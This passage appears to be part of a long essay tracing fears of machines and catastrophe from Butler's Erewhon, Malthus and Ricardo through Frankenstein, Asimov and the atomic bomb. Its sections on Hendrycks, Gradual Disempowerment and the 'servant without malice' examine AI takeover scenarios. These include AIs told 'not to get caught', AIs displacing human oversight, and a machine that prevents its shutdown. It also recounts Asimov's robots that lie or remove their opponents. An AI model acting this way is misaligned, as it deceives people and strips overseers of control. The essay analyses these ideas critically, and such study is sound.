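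He expanded the letter in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a traveller who finds a country that long ago destroyed its advanced machines. The traveller translates the treatise that persuaded the Erewhonians to do it. In the opening chapter, its author says he fears how quickly machines are changing, rather than any existing machine, and wants people to stop them while they can. By the closing chapter, the argument is openly Malthusian. Steam power has let the population grow, so taking it away would be like doubling the population without any more food. People therefore cannot give up the machines without great suffering, and the longer they wait, the worse it will be.

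Butler also dealt with the most obvious objection, that machines do not compete with one another as animals do. The treatise answers that they "have got man to do their struggling for them". A manufacturer with poor machines loses business to one with better machines, so people must keep improving them even if they dislike where this leads and the machines themselves want nothing.

Butler disowned the theory in a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, calling it "obviously absurd" and saying he had first worked it out "for mere fun". He had put it in the novel to show how easily a clever writer can defend nonsense, and his hidden target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which Joseph Butler had defended Christianity by comparing it with nature. Some reviewers had thought he was making fun of Darwin, so he had a reason to play the chapters down. But he made much the same denial in his preface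 to the second edition, where he hinted at a satire on the "specious misuse of analogy" without naming Joseph Butler's book.

Butler wrote about machines in 1863, twice in 1865 and again in 1872, which suggests he may not have been only joking. One of the 1865 articles treats machines as extra limbs, so that a spade lengthens the arm and a train is a foot that five hundred people can share. This idea returns in *Erewhon* as the one serious reply to the treatise. In a preface of 1901, Butler recalled that the limb idea had led him to a theory of his own that he still believed to be "quite sound". He seems to have been serious about the likeness between machines and living things, but to have treated the takeover as an exercise in plausible argument. Alan Turing later took the takeover more seriously than Butler did when he cited *Erewhon*.

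The novel's reception also shows how easily people mistake resemblance for borrowing. Many people assumed that Butler wrote it because of the success of *The Coming Race*, Edward Bulwer-Lytton's 1871 novel about a superior people living underground. Butler said he had finished all but the last twenty pages and a few added sentences before he saw an advertisement for Bulwer-Lytton's book. When he finally read it, he was surprised by how many small similarities there were. Yet when George Eliot imagined self-repairing machines replacing humanity in *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), he accused her of copying him. Eliot had read Darwin within days of publication and lived among scientists, so she could have reached the idea on her own.

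### Losing work to machines

Eliot's machines first take the jobs of the least skilled, then those of the most skilled, and finally take over the earth. Many people also combine the fear of losing work with the fear of being replaced as a species, but the first is much older and better supported. Between 1811 and 1816, English textile workers known as Luddites broke stocking frames and other machines because their pay was threatened, not because they thought the machines were alive.

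The economist David Ricardo had assumed that labour-saving machines were good for everyone once displaced workers found new jobs. He changed his mind in a chapter on machinery added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1821). Ricardo imagined a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is invested in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays workers who produce food and other necessities. Each year their goods are worth £15,000, which leaves £2,000 in profit. One year he sets half the workers to building a machine, so he finishes with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. After taking his usual £2,000 to live on, he has only £5,500 left for wages. The machine keeps his profit at £2,000, but the fund that pays workers has shrunk by more than half.

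Ricardo concluded that workers' belief that machines often harm them was "not founded on prejudice and error". He still opposed discouraging machinery. He argued that inventions arrive gradually, and that cheaper goods make it easier to save and invest, which can eventually employ people again. He also argued that if one country refused machines, its capital would go abroad and employ nobody at home.

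Ricardo's chapter is partly Malthusian, because he calls the unemployed a "redundant" population, meaning more people than the available funds can support. He also considered a farmer who could earn more by feeding horses the food that supports fifty labourers. In that case, the horses would eat what people would have eaten. But the owners of horses and machines gain by using them, so a change in ownership or taxes could in principle compensate the workers. In *Erewhon* the owners lose as well, because competition forces them to serve the machines. People can fear for their jobs without believing any of this, so a survey that finds widespread worry about AI and employment does not show that people have a Malthusian fear of being replaced by machines.

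### The population bomb and the model of the world

For most of the nineteenth century, scarcity frightened scholars more than the public. From the 1860s British intellectuals debated whether industry would end when the coal ran out, but Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* argues that this "coal question" made almost no impression on ordinary people. The public did take notice a century later, when the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb* (1968). He opened it by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s. The book sold millions of copies, and Ehrlich became a regular guest on American television.

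There were terrible famines in the 1970s, including one in Bangladesh, but nothing on the scale Ehrlich predicted. His forecast failed for the same two reasons as Malthus's. New varieties of wheat and rice, grown with more fertiliser and irrigation, raised harvests in the countries Ehrlich thought beyond help. India's wheat crop grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. World population growth also peaked at roughly 2 percent a year around the time his book came out, and has since fallen below 1 percent.

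The economist Julian Simon believed that more people meant more inventors, and that shortages would prompt them to find substitutes. In 1980 he offered to bet that any raw materials his opponents chose would become cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and on paper bought $200 worth of each. The losing side would pay the difference between $1,000 and the price of the same quantities in September 1990, after allowing for inflation. The world's population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

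This result is too weak to refute Malthus, though people often present it as a refutation. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, in *Luck or Skill?* (2010), repeated the bet for other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. Metal prices also rise and fall with recessions and cartels, and are a poor measure of whether people have enough to eat. The harvests and birth rates are better evidence against Ehrlich than the wager.

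*The Limits to Growth* (1972) made a more careful case. Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, officials and business leaders. They used a computer model called World3, which links population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources across the world as a whole. In the model, population and industry each feed their own growth, but farmland and resources are limited. The researchers assumed that in 1970 the world had enough non-renewable resources to last 250 years at that year's rate of use. As these run down, industry must spend more of its capital extracting what is left. Pollution does harm only after a delay, so growth can pass a safe level before anyone feels the damage.

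The "standard run" assumed that the world would go on much as it had before 1970. In this run, industrial output rises until the early twenty-first century and then falls, because extracting resources takes the capital that industry needs to renew itself. Food and medical services decline with it. Population keeps growing for some decades and then drops as the death rate rises. When the researchers doubled the assumed resources, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse instead. The model settled into a lasting balance only in runs where people deliberately limited both births and industrial growth. Meadows and colleagues stressed that the curves showed how the system tended to behave and did not predict dates.

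Christopher Freeman, an economist at the University of Sussex, called this "Malthus with a computer". His colleagues found that they could postpone or avoid collapse by letting technology steadily improve the supply of resources and the control of pollution. Malthus and Ravenstone had nearly the same disagreement. Growth must eventually hit a limit if invention can add only a fixed amount, but the limit keeps moving if invention itself keeps growing.

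Later data have matched World3 better than they have matched Ehrlich's predictions. Graham Turner of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared the model with data from 1970 to 2000 and reported in 2008 that the standard run fitted better than the two alternatives he tested. In 2021 the researcher Gaya Herrington compared a later version of the model with newer data. The closest fits were a run with extra resources that ends in collapse and a run with rapid technical progress that avoids the worst of it. These two runs barely differ before about 2020, so the data so far support the model's account of growth, but its prediction of decline remains almost untested.

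Both books helped make scarcity a popular fear, but neither has machines competing with people, so a reader who accepted everything in them would have no new reason to fear AI. Their arguments are closer to some present-day opposition to data centres, which use a lot of electricity and water.

### Machines that multiply

The two developments that helped people escape Malthus's prediction may not work the same way for machines. Richer parents chose to have fewer children, but anyone with the hardware can copy a computer program as often as it pays. The economist Robin Hanson built a detailed forecast on this difference in *The Age of Em* (2016). He supposes that engineers learn to copy a human brain into software. An employer who needs a good lawyer can then copy an existing one, and will keep doing so while a copy earns more than it costs to run. Competition between the copies pushes wages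 down to the price of the electricity and hardware they need. If most minds refuse to be copied on those terms, the few that agree will soon make up most of the population.

Hanson's forecast uses Malthus's wage mechanism, with computing power in place of food. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) explicitly discusses a "Malthusian principle" in human history before applying it to digital minds. Hanson's forecast is less bleak for ordinary humans than it sounds, since he expects them to lose their jobs but live on their investments. The main objection is that the forecast depends on brain copying. Present AI systems are not copies of people, and a program that needs no wage cannot be poor in the way Malthus's labourers were.

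Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in California, makes the more general argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development meets the conditions for natural selection. Natural selection can act on nonliving things as long as they vary, new versions keep traits of older ones, and some versions spread better than others. Companies build many different AI systems, copy the successful ones and abandon the rest. A new generation could take minutes, while a human one takes decades.

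Hendrycks then argues that even if some developers build considerate AIs, ruthless ones will outcompete them. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options and will do better when breaking the law gives it an advantage. Companies that keep people checking every decision will also fall behind those that don't. Over time, AIs will make more of the important decisions, including how to design the next AIs, and the original designers' intentions will matter less. Hendrycks calls the surviving systems "selfish" because of how they behave, not because they have feelings. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which summarises the argument, applies the word even to an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that they understand less well, because this reduces human control. Many useful products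 would count as selfish under so broad a definition, which makes the claim that selfish AIs will spread easier to defend but less alarming.

Hendrycks credits Darwin, referring to "Darwinian logic" in his abstract. He mentions Malthus in neither the abstract nor the introduction, so any debt to Malthus comes through biology. The paper keeps the premises that competitors can multiply quickly and that those who fall behind lose out. It drops Malthus's premises about sexual passion and the arithmetic growth of food, and the competition is instead for customers, money and influence over decisions. Without Malthus's limit on food, the argument no longer explains why those who fall behind would die. A type that multiplies faster will make up a growing share of the total even when there is plenty for everyone, and those with a smaller share need not starve. For selection among AIs to kill people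 or make them destitute, the AIs must also take something that people cannot live without, such as land, energy or the power to make laws.

Hendrycks argues that people choose AI systems under pressure, because a company or an army that turns down an effective but less scrupulous system may lose to one that accepts it. He is answering the usual objection that people do the selecting. Dog breeders produced animals that obey them, and customers will presumably prefer AI systems that do as they ask. Butler had already made both points. In 1863 he wrote that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals, and in *Erewhon* he explained why this gives people less control than they suppose.

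How well the reply works depends on the rules of the competition. If courts made companies pay heavily for what their AI systems did, systems that obey the law would spread. Hendrycks accepts this, and proposes regulation and other institutions that reward cooperation. Selection also doesn't always favour ruthlessness. Around 1867 the economist Alfred Marshall described an imaginary machine that could learn and reproduce, and thought natural selection might give its descendants sympathy and moral character. Hendrycks argues that the conditions that made people kind to one another may not hold between AIs and humans, for instance because they are not related and may have little to offer each other.

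*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, makes a related argument that doesn't depend on machines being selfish. Governments and companies have looked after people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, that incentive disappears, and people could slowly lose their influence without any AI system rebelling. This would remove the reassurance that Ricardo and Butler both found in human usefulness. Ricardo was sure that machines could not work "without the assistance of men", and Butler expected kind treatment for as long as people remained useful.

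No country has yet tested how well its voters would do if hardly anyone's work was needed. Critics can point out that pensioners do no paid work and governments still support them, largely because they vote. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves.

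## Frankenstein and the creation that turns on its maker

People use the name Frankenstein for almost any invention that harms those who made it. In Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, the creature turns on his maker for abandoning him, but in the plays and films through which most people know the story, the blame lies elsewhere. Several other tales of dangerous creations now go by the same name. What goes wrong differs from one tale to another, so a person's idea of how to make AI safe may depend on which one they have in mind.

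### The creature and his mate

Victor Frankenstein, a student from Geneva, works for nearly two years to give life to a body he has assembled from corpses. He succeeds one night in November, finds the result hideous and runs out of the room. When he returns the next day and sees that the creature has gone, he claps his hands for joy.

The creature hides in a hovel beside a cottage and learns to speak and read by watching the family who live there. He secretly gathers firewood for them, but when he shows himself they drive him off. Later he saves a girl from drowning, and a man who takes him for an attacker shoots him. By the time he reaches Geneva he has sworn revenge on humanity, and he strangles Victor's young brother after learning that the boy is a Frankenstein. He tells Victor, "I am malicious because I am miserable", and asks for a female companion, promising to live with her in the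 wilds of South America.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Our ‘Frankenstein’ fixation* (2026), Deidre Lynch, who teaches the novel at Harvard, describes this as a plea for justice. Shelley wrote when people were discussing equal rights but had few laws to secure them. Lynch also admires how Shelley lets readers hear about a repulsive monster before he speaks, and then discover that he is eloquent and perhaps more human than Victor.

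Victor agrees to the request, partly because he thinks a maker owes his creature some happiness. He has half finished the female on a remote Orkney island when he changes his mind. His reasons fill about a page and include the novel's only real argument about human extinction. He has no idea what the female's character will be, and she could be far worse than the male. The male has sworn to avoid people, but she may refuse "to comply with a compact made before her creation". The two might also hate each other. Otherwise they would have children, and "a race of devils" might make the existence of the human species "precarious and full of terror". Victor decides that he has no right to put humanity at risk for his own peace. He tears the female apart while the creature watches through the window.

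Victor's reasoning is partly sound, since nobody can question a being about its intentions before it exists, and one creature's promise does not bind another. His step from there to extinction is weaker. He never explains how a family living on berries in South America would endanger everyone else, and he does not consider making a female who cannot have children. Like Malthus in his reply to Shelley's father, he fears a growing population, but he does not mention food running short. He seems to be thinking of the creature's strength and hardiness, since he has already said that humans are powerless to fight a being who can live in the ice caves of glaciers.

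Victor's precaution also provokes the creature to kill Victor's closest friend and then his bride, Elizabeth, on their wedding night. Victor dies in the Arctic while hunting the creature, still convinced that his duty to humanity outweighed his duty to his creation. The creature then asks why he should be the only criminal when all humanity has wronged him. Shelley gives both of them long speeches and does not say who is right.

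### From neglect to forbidden knowledge

The first stage version, Richard Brinsley Peake's *Presumption; or, The Fate of Frankenstein*, opened at the English Opera House in London in 1823 and ran for 37 performances. According to Romantic Circles' *Plays of Frankenstein*, the play's success inspired comic imitations at other theatres, and Henry Milner had a rival version on stage within a month. Peake's title refers to a different offence from the one the creature complains of in the novel. Chemers writes in *Presumption* that Frankenstein's crime in the plays and films is presuming to take God's role as creator.

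Peake also made the creature mute, so the play lost the creature's long and persuasive accusation in the novel that Victor neglected him. AM Digital's *Playing God* suggests that Peake wanted an air of pantomime, which would have suited a theatre that could not legally stage ordinary spoken drama. If so, a licensing rule helped to change what the story meant. Grande traces a line from Peake's silent monster to the one Boris Karloff played in the 1930s.

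*It lives!*, a study of the nineteenth-century stage versions, argues that the plays may have inspired some of Shelley's changes in the 1831 edition, in which the word "presumption" appears. In her introduction to that edition, she wrote that it would be frightful for a human being "to mock the stupendous mechanism of the Creator of the world".

James Whale's 1931 film opens with a man warning the audience about a scientist who tried to make a man "without reckoning upon God". The film took the assistant Fritz from Peake's play, and its cry of "It's alive!" echoes a line there. It also added a new explanation for the violence. Fritz drops the healthy brain and brings Frankenstein a criminal's brain instead, so the creature may be dangerous because of a faulty part. Fritz also torments the creature with a burning torch, which partly keeps Shelley's point that mistreatment makes it violent.

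The film also reverses the novel's river rescue. Karloff's creature plays with a small girl who is floating flowers on a lake. When the flowers run out, he throws her in, apparently expecting her to float too, and she drowns. He means her no harm, and speeches about God don't apply to what he has done.

The lesson about forbidden knowledge was already in the 1818 text. Victor warns the explorer who rescues him that acquiring knowledge is dangerous, and tells him to avoid ambition. But he then wonders why he is saying so, since "another may succeed". The plays and the film kept the warning and left out most of what qualified or competed with it.

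### Four plots under one name

The Czech writer Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920, introduced the word "robot", from *robota*, meaning forced labour. His robots are made of an artificial living substance, and the factory that produces them leaves out everything a worker does not need. They take over all the work, governments use them as soldiers, and people stop having children. The robots kill everyone except one man, whom they order to rediscover the lost formula for making more of them.

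The literary scholar Roslynn Haynes describes this as a revolt against "exploitative, ineffectual masters" in Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over*, an extract from her book on fictional scientists. Čapek's characters offer other explanations. One of the factory's scientists has secretly made some robots more sensitive, at the request of a woman who pitied them. The business manager says nobody at the factory really decided how many robots to make, because the whole world was demanding them. Butler had made a similar point about manufacturers having to keep improving their machines.

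The golem of Jewish legend is a clay figure that a rabbi brings to life with holy words. In the best-known version, Rabbi Loew of Prague makes one in the sixteenth century to protect the ghetto from attack. Barthelmess and Furbach recount in *Do we need Asimov's Laws?* (2014) that the rabbi had to deactivate it every Sabbath, and that it became a monster when he once forgot. The danger there comes from a lapse in supervision, whereas in a tale from a collection that the rabbi Yudl Rosenberg published in 1909, it comes from literal obedience. Rabbi Loew's wife tells the golem to fetch water, and it floods the house because nobody has told it when to stop.

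Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797) has a similar flood. An apprentice left alone in the house orders a broom to fetch water for a bath, then forgets the word that would stop it. He splits the broom with an axe, and both halves fetch water. The broom never disobeys him, and the flood stops when his master comes home and says the right words.

Shelley's subtitle, "The Modern Prometheus", refers to the Titan whom Zeus chained to a rock for giving fire to humanity. In some versions, Prometheus also makes the first people out of clay. Faust, a scholar in German legend, promises his soul to the devil in return for knowledge and power. Prometheus and Faust both suffer because a higher power punishes them, even though what they obtained may work perfectly well. Humanity, for example, kept the fire and benefited from it.

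| Plot | Cause of the harm | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The rejected creature (*Frankenstein*, 1818) | His maker deserts him and other people attack him | Care, company and education |
| The revolt of made workers (*R.U.R.*) | People exploit the robots, arm them and come to depend on them | Better treatment, or fewer robots and no weapons |
| The servant that obeys too literally (Goethe's broom, some golem tales) | An order omits something its giver took for granted, and he cannot cancel it | A more complete order, or a reliable way to stop |
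| The maker who suffers for pride (Prometheus, Faust, *Presumption*) | The maker breaks a limit that a god has set | Leaving the work alone |

These remedies can conflict. A reader of Shelley's novel would tell Victor to stay with his creature and raise him, while someone who had only seen the play *Presumption* would tell Victor never to make him. Kindness would not have stopped the enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" from flooding the house.

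### The servant without malice

Many AI safety researchers worry that a capable system will pursue a badly specified goal without malice, like the calculating machine in Bostrom's example. Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" comes closest to this worry, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener used the story to warn about learning machines.

The comparison is imperfect because the broom does not understand that the apprentice wants a dry floor. A superintelligence would presumably understand what its makers had meant, but could still pursue the goal they had actually given it. The apprentice only has to remember a word to stop the broom, but in the modern argument the machine might foresee that its makers would try to switch it off, and prevent them, because it could not reach its goal once it had stopped.

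Shelley and Čapek both wrote about creations that plan ahead and outwit people, but those creations act out of resentment. The modern claim combines an equally capable opponent with the cause of harm in Goethe's poem, where the broom does what it was told. None of the four plots has both. Yudkowsky and Soares depart further from Goethe, because they think current methods could not reliably give a machine the intended goal even if somebody worded it perfectly. Being more careful than Goethe's apprentice would therefore not be enough to make people safe.

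Fiction has made the idea of a machine with a fixed goal familiar. Haynes observes that fictional robots typically stand for "the unswerving pursuit of a predetermined end regardless of the consequences". Most of these stories also include a rebellion, though, and audiences could easily remember the rebellion and forget the goal.

Automatic systems have already caused harm without wanting anything. The ANU Reporter, a magazine of the Australian National University, cites "robo-debt", an Australian government programme that used automated data-matching to pursue tens of thousands of people for money they did not owe. It also blames trading algorithms for the "flash crash" of 2010, which wiped a trillion dollars off the American stock market in 36 minutes. Robo-debt resembles Goethe's poem in that officials trusted a process that could not detect its own mistakes. But people could shut the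 programme down, so it is not evidence of whether a more capable system would resist being shut down.

### Asimov's cure and its side effects

The American science fiction writer Isaac Asimov was tired of stories in which robots destroyed their makers. He called the fear that they would the "Frankenstein complex" and thought it irrational. His alternative drew on Eando Binder's story "I, Robot" (1939), in which people blame a gentle robot for his maker's accidental death and hunt him. The robot understands their horror only when he reads *Frankenstein*. Asimov documented this borrowing unusually fully. In a passage that Haynes quotes, he names Binder's story, says what caught his attention in it, and recalls that he began his own first robot story two months after reading it.

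Asimov set out his Three Laws of Robotics in the story "Runaround" (1942). The first forbids robots to hurt people or to stand by while people get hurt. The second requires them to obey human instructions unless doing so would break the first. The third requires them to protect themselves unless doing so would break either of the first two. A robot built this way could not turn on people as Shelley's creature and Čapek's rebels do, even if it held a grudge against them.

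But a writer needs something to go wrong, and in Asimov's stories the laws themselves are often the cause. In "Runaround" two men on Mercury casually order a robot to fetch selenium from a pool. The robot is expensive, so its makers have strengthened its drive to protect itself, and there is danger near the pool. It circles at the distance where the weak order and the strong drive balance, while the men's protection against the heat is failing. One of them has to walk into danger so that the first law overrides both. In "Liar!" (1941) a robot that can read minds tells people whatever they want to hear, because the truth would hurt them. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) the machines that manage the world economy quietly remove their opponents from influential positions to protect humanity, which has lost control of its future without noticing.

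Asimov ruled out rebellion and so arrived at the plot of the over-literal servant. His robots follow their rules, with results that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee. Haynes also thinks the stories undermine Asimov's optimism, but for a different reason. She notes that the robots outshine the human characters, and that malfunctions nearly always result from some human failure of perception or logic.

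Barthelmess and Furbach object that Asimov's laws rest on the fear they were supposed to cure, since nobody would need such rules unless robots were dangerous. They point out that engineers gave cars automatic braking, which protects people, without building in the laws. They do want a ban on military robots that would break the first law. Their braking example works for machines with one narrow task, but it is less reassuring about systems that choose their own means to an end, which is how Asimov's robots get into difficulty.

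### Shelley's novel in the age of AI

Guillermo del Toro's film *Frankenstein* (2025) prompted new comparisons with AI. According to WBUR's *What can 'Frankenstein' teach us about AI?* (2025), del Toro said that he wanted Victor's arrogance to resemble that of the "tech bros", but that his own concern was "natural stupidity", not artificial intelligence. The trailer used the slogan "Only monsters play God", which would also have suited Peake's play. The slogan led a technology writer to plan an essay about hubris, according to Every's *Frankenstein Is Not Your AI Metaphor (At Least, Not Like That)* (2025). After seeing the film twice, the writer decided that its message for AI was instead about creation and responsibility.

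Several newspaper and magazine writers have also returned to the novel's theme of neglect. *Time to rein in our Frankenstein monster* (Patricca, 2026), published in a Chicago newspaper, argues that Victor's great failure was abandoning his creature, and tells readers that "we are Victor now". *AI’s Frankenstein Moment* (Luzzi, 2026), published in *Time* magazine, argues that the novel can help people understand AI and deal with it. Kim, in *AI*, a column in the *Korea Herald*, warns that AI may become a monster if scientists fail to supervise it, and that it may threaten people in self-defence if they treat it as an enemy.

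The advice to supervise AI makes sense under most of the four plots, but the advice to be friendly to it depends on Shelley's, because it assumes that the system can resent how people treat it. If a machine is dangerous because its goal is wrong, rather than because it is lonely, kindness will not make it safer.

Swissinfo's *Frankenstein* highlights a scene about legal responsibility, in which Victor asks a Geneva magistrate to pursue the creature and the magistrate replies that he has no power against such a being. No court ever convicts Victor either. Swissinfo also quotes two scholars on how adaptable the book is. Mitzi Myers called it "the Swiss army knife of romanticism", and Sarah Marsh says that people can use it to talk about anything they want. This adaptability helps explain why writers invoke the novel whenever a new technology appears, but it weakens the case that the novel explains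 the fear of AI in particular, because a comparison that fits every invention can't explain why people fear one more than the rest.

Other scholars explain these fears by looking at the people who hold them. Tlili (2025), in *Between Fear and Desire, the "Monster" Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, applies "monster theory", seven theses by the literary scholar Jeffrey Jerome Cohen on what monsters reveal about the societies that imagine them. One thesis is that a monster embodies the fears and desires of a particular culture, and Tlili reads stories about murderous robots as expressions of anxiety about losing jobs, privacy and control. Another is that fear of the monster is really fear of oneself. Tlili's best example is bias, because a system that learns from human records can reproduce human prejudice, and people who recoil from its output are then recoiling from something of their own.

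The example shows that some of AI's faults come from people, but not that people who fear AI secretly fear themselves. A person can object to a biased system just because they worry it will refuse them a loan. Tlili offers the theory as an interpretation and does not test it on anyone. Testing it would be hard because it treats both fear of AI and enthusiasm for it as signs that AI is a monster.

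### Is it a Western fear?

If these stories produced the fear, people who grew up with different stories should feel it less. Japan is the usual example. Barthelmess and Furbach contrast killer robots in Western films with Astro Boy, the heroic robot child of Japanese comics, whom Japan's foreign ministry named in 2007 as its envoy for safe overseas travel. They explain the difference mainly by religion and industrial history. Judaism, Christianity and Islam forbid people to act like God, while in Shinto, Japan's traditional religion, even objects have spirit. Europe's industrial revolution brought misery and led workers to smash machines, whereas industry in post-war Japan raised living standards.

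Their own account of history makes the religious explanation doubtful. They describe several centuries of European automata that could write, draw or play music, and they find no sign that the builders, who lived in Christian societies, thought such machines dangerous. If a ban on playing God produced the fear of robots, it took centuries to do so. The industrial explanation fits the dates better, but it understates the hardship of Japan's industrialization. Japanese industry began to grow in the nineteenth century, and many of the young women who worked in its textile mills endured long hours and disease.

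Japanese stories also include creations that turn on people. In one medieval tale, household tools come to life and take revenge after their owners throw them out. The plot is close to Shelley's, and it relies on the belief in living objects that is supposed to make Japanese people comfortable with robots. Similarly, Astro Boy begins with a scientist who builds a robot to replace his dead son, rejects him because he does not grow, and sells him to a circus. In 1970, the Japanese robot designer Masahiro Mori proposed that robots become disturbing when they look almost human, an effect now known as the "uncanny valley".

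The few direct comparisons do not show the expected gap. Karl MacDorman and colleagues studied university staff in Japan and the United States. Barthelmess and Furbach concede that these experiments failed to prove any difference, but suggest that highly educated people may be unusual. In 2007 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues reported a survey of negative attitudes to robots among 467 people in seven countries. The Americans were the most positive group, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half the participants came from online communities devoted to Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the sample did not represent the countries well.

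Both studies also asked about robots, and someone fond of a robot dog may still fear a superintelligence. Comparing cultures is even harder because their stories travel. A Tokyo theatre staged *R.U.R.* in 1924, only a few years after its Czech premiere. Kim's warning about AI appeared in a Seoul newspaper, and its plot came from a Mexican director's film of an English novel.

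## The atomic bomb and the computer in charge of it

Victor Frankenstein destroys his second creature because he thinks he has no right to risk the survival of the human species. In 1942 the physicists planning the atomic bomb had to consider whether a real device might kill everyone. By then scientists had been joking about such an accident for nearly forty years, and the public had feared for two decades what new weapons would do in the next war.

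### Radium, Wells and the next war

In 1902 and 1903 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy, working in Montreal, found that radioactive atoms turn into atoms of other elements and release far more energy for their weight than any explosive. A colleague reported Rutherford's joke that "some fool in a laboratory might blow up the universe unawares". In 1904 Soddy warned an audience of military engineers that whoever learned to release this energy at will could destroy the earth.

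H. G. Wells's dedication to *The World Set Free* (1914) acknowledges that the novel owes long passages to a chapter of Soddy's *The Interpretation of Radium*. In the story, airmen drop "atomic bombs" by hand, and each bomb goes on exploding long after it lands. The bombs wreck about two hundred cities. The survivors then set up a world government and use atomic energy to free people from hard labour. Because a better order replaces the old one, the plot is closer to Revelation than to Byron's "Darkness".

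The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read Wells's novel in 1932. A year later he worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might release atomic energy, and he assigned his patent to the British navy to keep it secret. He later explained that he knew what the invention would mean because he had read Wells. His testimony is unusually good evidence that a novel changed what a scientist did, although the physics was his own. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a study by Katja Grace which found that his secrecy efforts had limited or ambiguous success.

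Few members of the public knew of these worries. Palladium argues that the public first came to fear technological doom just after the First World War, when nearly every commentator in the West began to warn that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. Its examples include T. A. Rickard, who ended a 1932 history of metals by asking whether humanity would follow the Gadarene swine over the cliff, and Olaf Stapledon, whose novel *Last and First Men* (1930) describes poison gas killing everyone in Europe. It also cites the League of Nations and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as signs that the fear influenced statesmen.

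This evidence is weaker than the claim. Rickard and Stapledon show what authors thought. The naval treaty limited warships, which nobody expected to end civilisation, and governments also signed it to save money. The actions of ordinary people are better evidence. In 1934 and 1935 more than 11 million people in Britain voted in the unofficial Peace Ballot, and over 90 percent of them favoured international disarmament. During the Munich crisis of 1938 the British government handed out about 38 million gas masks. These figures show that the public feared bombing, but people who expected a gas attack on their street did not necessarily expect civilisation to end.

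It is also not certain that this fear was the first. Wells had described air war destroying civilisation in *The War in the Air* (1908), and in 1909 people all over Britain reported seeing German airships that did not exist. But those people mostly feared spies and invasion, which a country can survive. Palladium is probably right, at least about Western countries, but opinion polling began only in the mid-1930s, so nobody can measure how many people held the fear when it started.

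### What the bomb added

Palladium notes that Rickard described a trend without naming the weapon that would destroy civilisation. After the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, anyone could identify that weapon as the atomic bomb. The people who understood the bomb best were the ones warning about it. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control before the bomb existed, and in July 1945 about seventy scientists signed Szilard's petition urging President Truman not to use it on Japan without first offering terms. In 1946 the National Committee on Atomic Information made a short film, *One World or None*, to argue for international control.

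Unlike prophets and novelists, the scientists who warned about the atomic bomb could explain how the harm would happen. They were also criticising their own work, which made it harder to accuse them of ignorance or envy. AI researchers who warn about the systems they build are in a similar position, and some have studied the precedent. Grace, for example, studied Szilard for lessons about AI.

The bombs of 1945 could destroy cities but could not wipe out humanity. Fear of extinction grew with the hydrogen bomb, which the United States first tested in 1952, then with radioactive fallout and, in the 1980s, with the theory of nuclear winter. Only one early scenario involved a single explosion killing everyone, and the physicists examined it in secret.

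### Could an explosion burn the air?

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered a few theoretical physicists in Berkeley, California. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), they included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski. Teller was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, in which an atomic explosion would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. In a 1991 interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled Teller asking what such heat would do to the air.

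Air is mostly nitrogen. If two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough, they can turn into carbon and oxygen and release energy. Teller asked whether that energy could heat the surrounding air enough to start more reactions, and so on around the planet. Oppenheimer thought it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago. Meanwhile Bethe calculated how often two nitrogen nuclei, which repel each other because both are positively charged, would get close enough to react. He found it "incredibly unlikely", and Teller soon agreed. Teller later asked Konopinski to do a fuller calculation.

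The fuller calculation compared the rates at which hot air would gain energy from nuclear reactions and lose it as radiation from its fast-moving electrons. The radiation would escape because air is transparent to it. The burning could spread only if the gain exceeded the loss. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set this out in a secret report dated August 1946. Where they were unsure, they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger, such as supposing that nitrogen nuclei react practically whenever they meet. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, but the margin narrowed as the air got hotter and fell to a factor of about 1.6 at roughly a hundred billion degrees.

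Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's answer to this difficulty. Reaching such temperatures would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, or a cube ten metres on each side. Even then, radiation passing through so much hot air would collide with electrons and carry away more of their energy. Physicists call these collisions Compton scattering, after Arthur Compton, whom Oppenheimer had alarmed.

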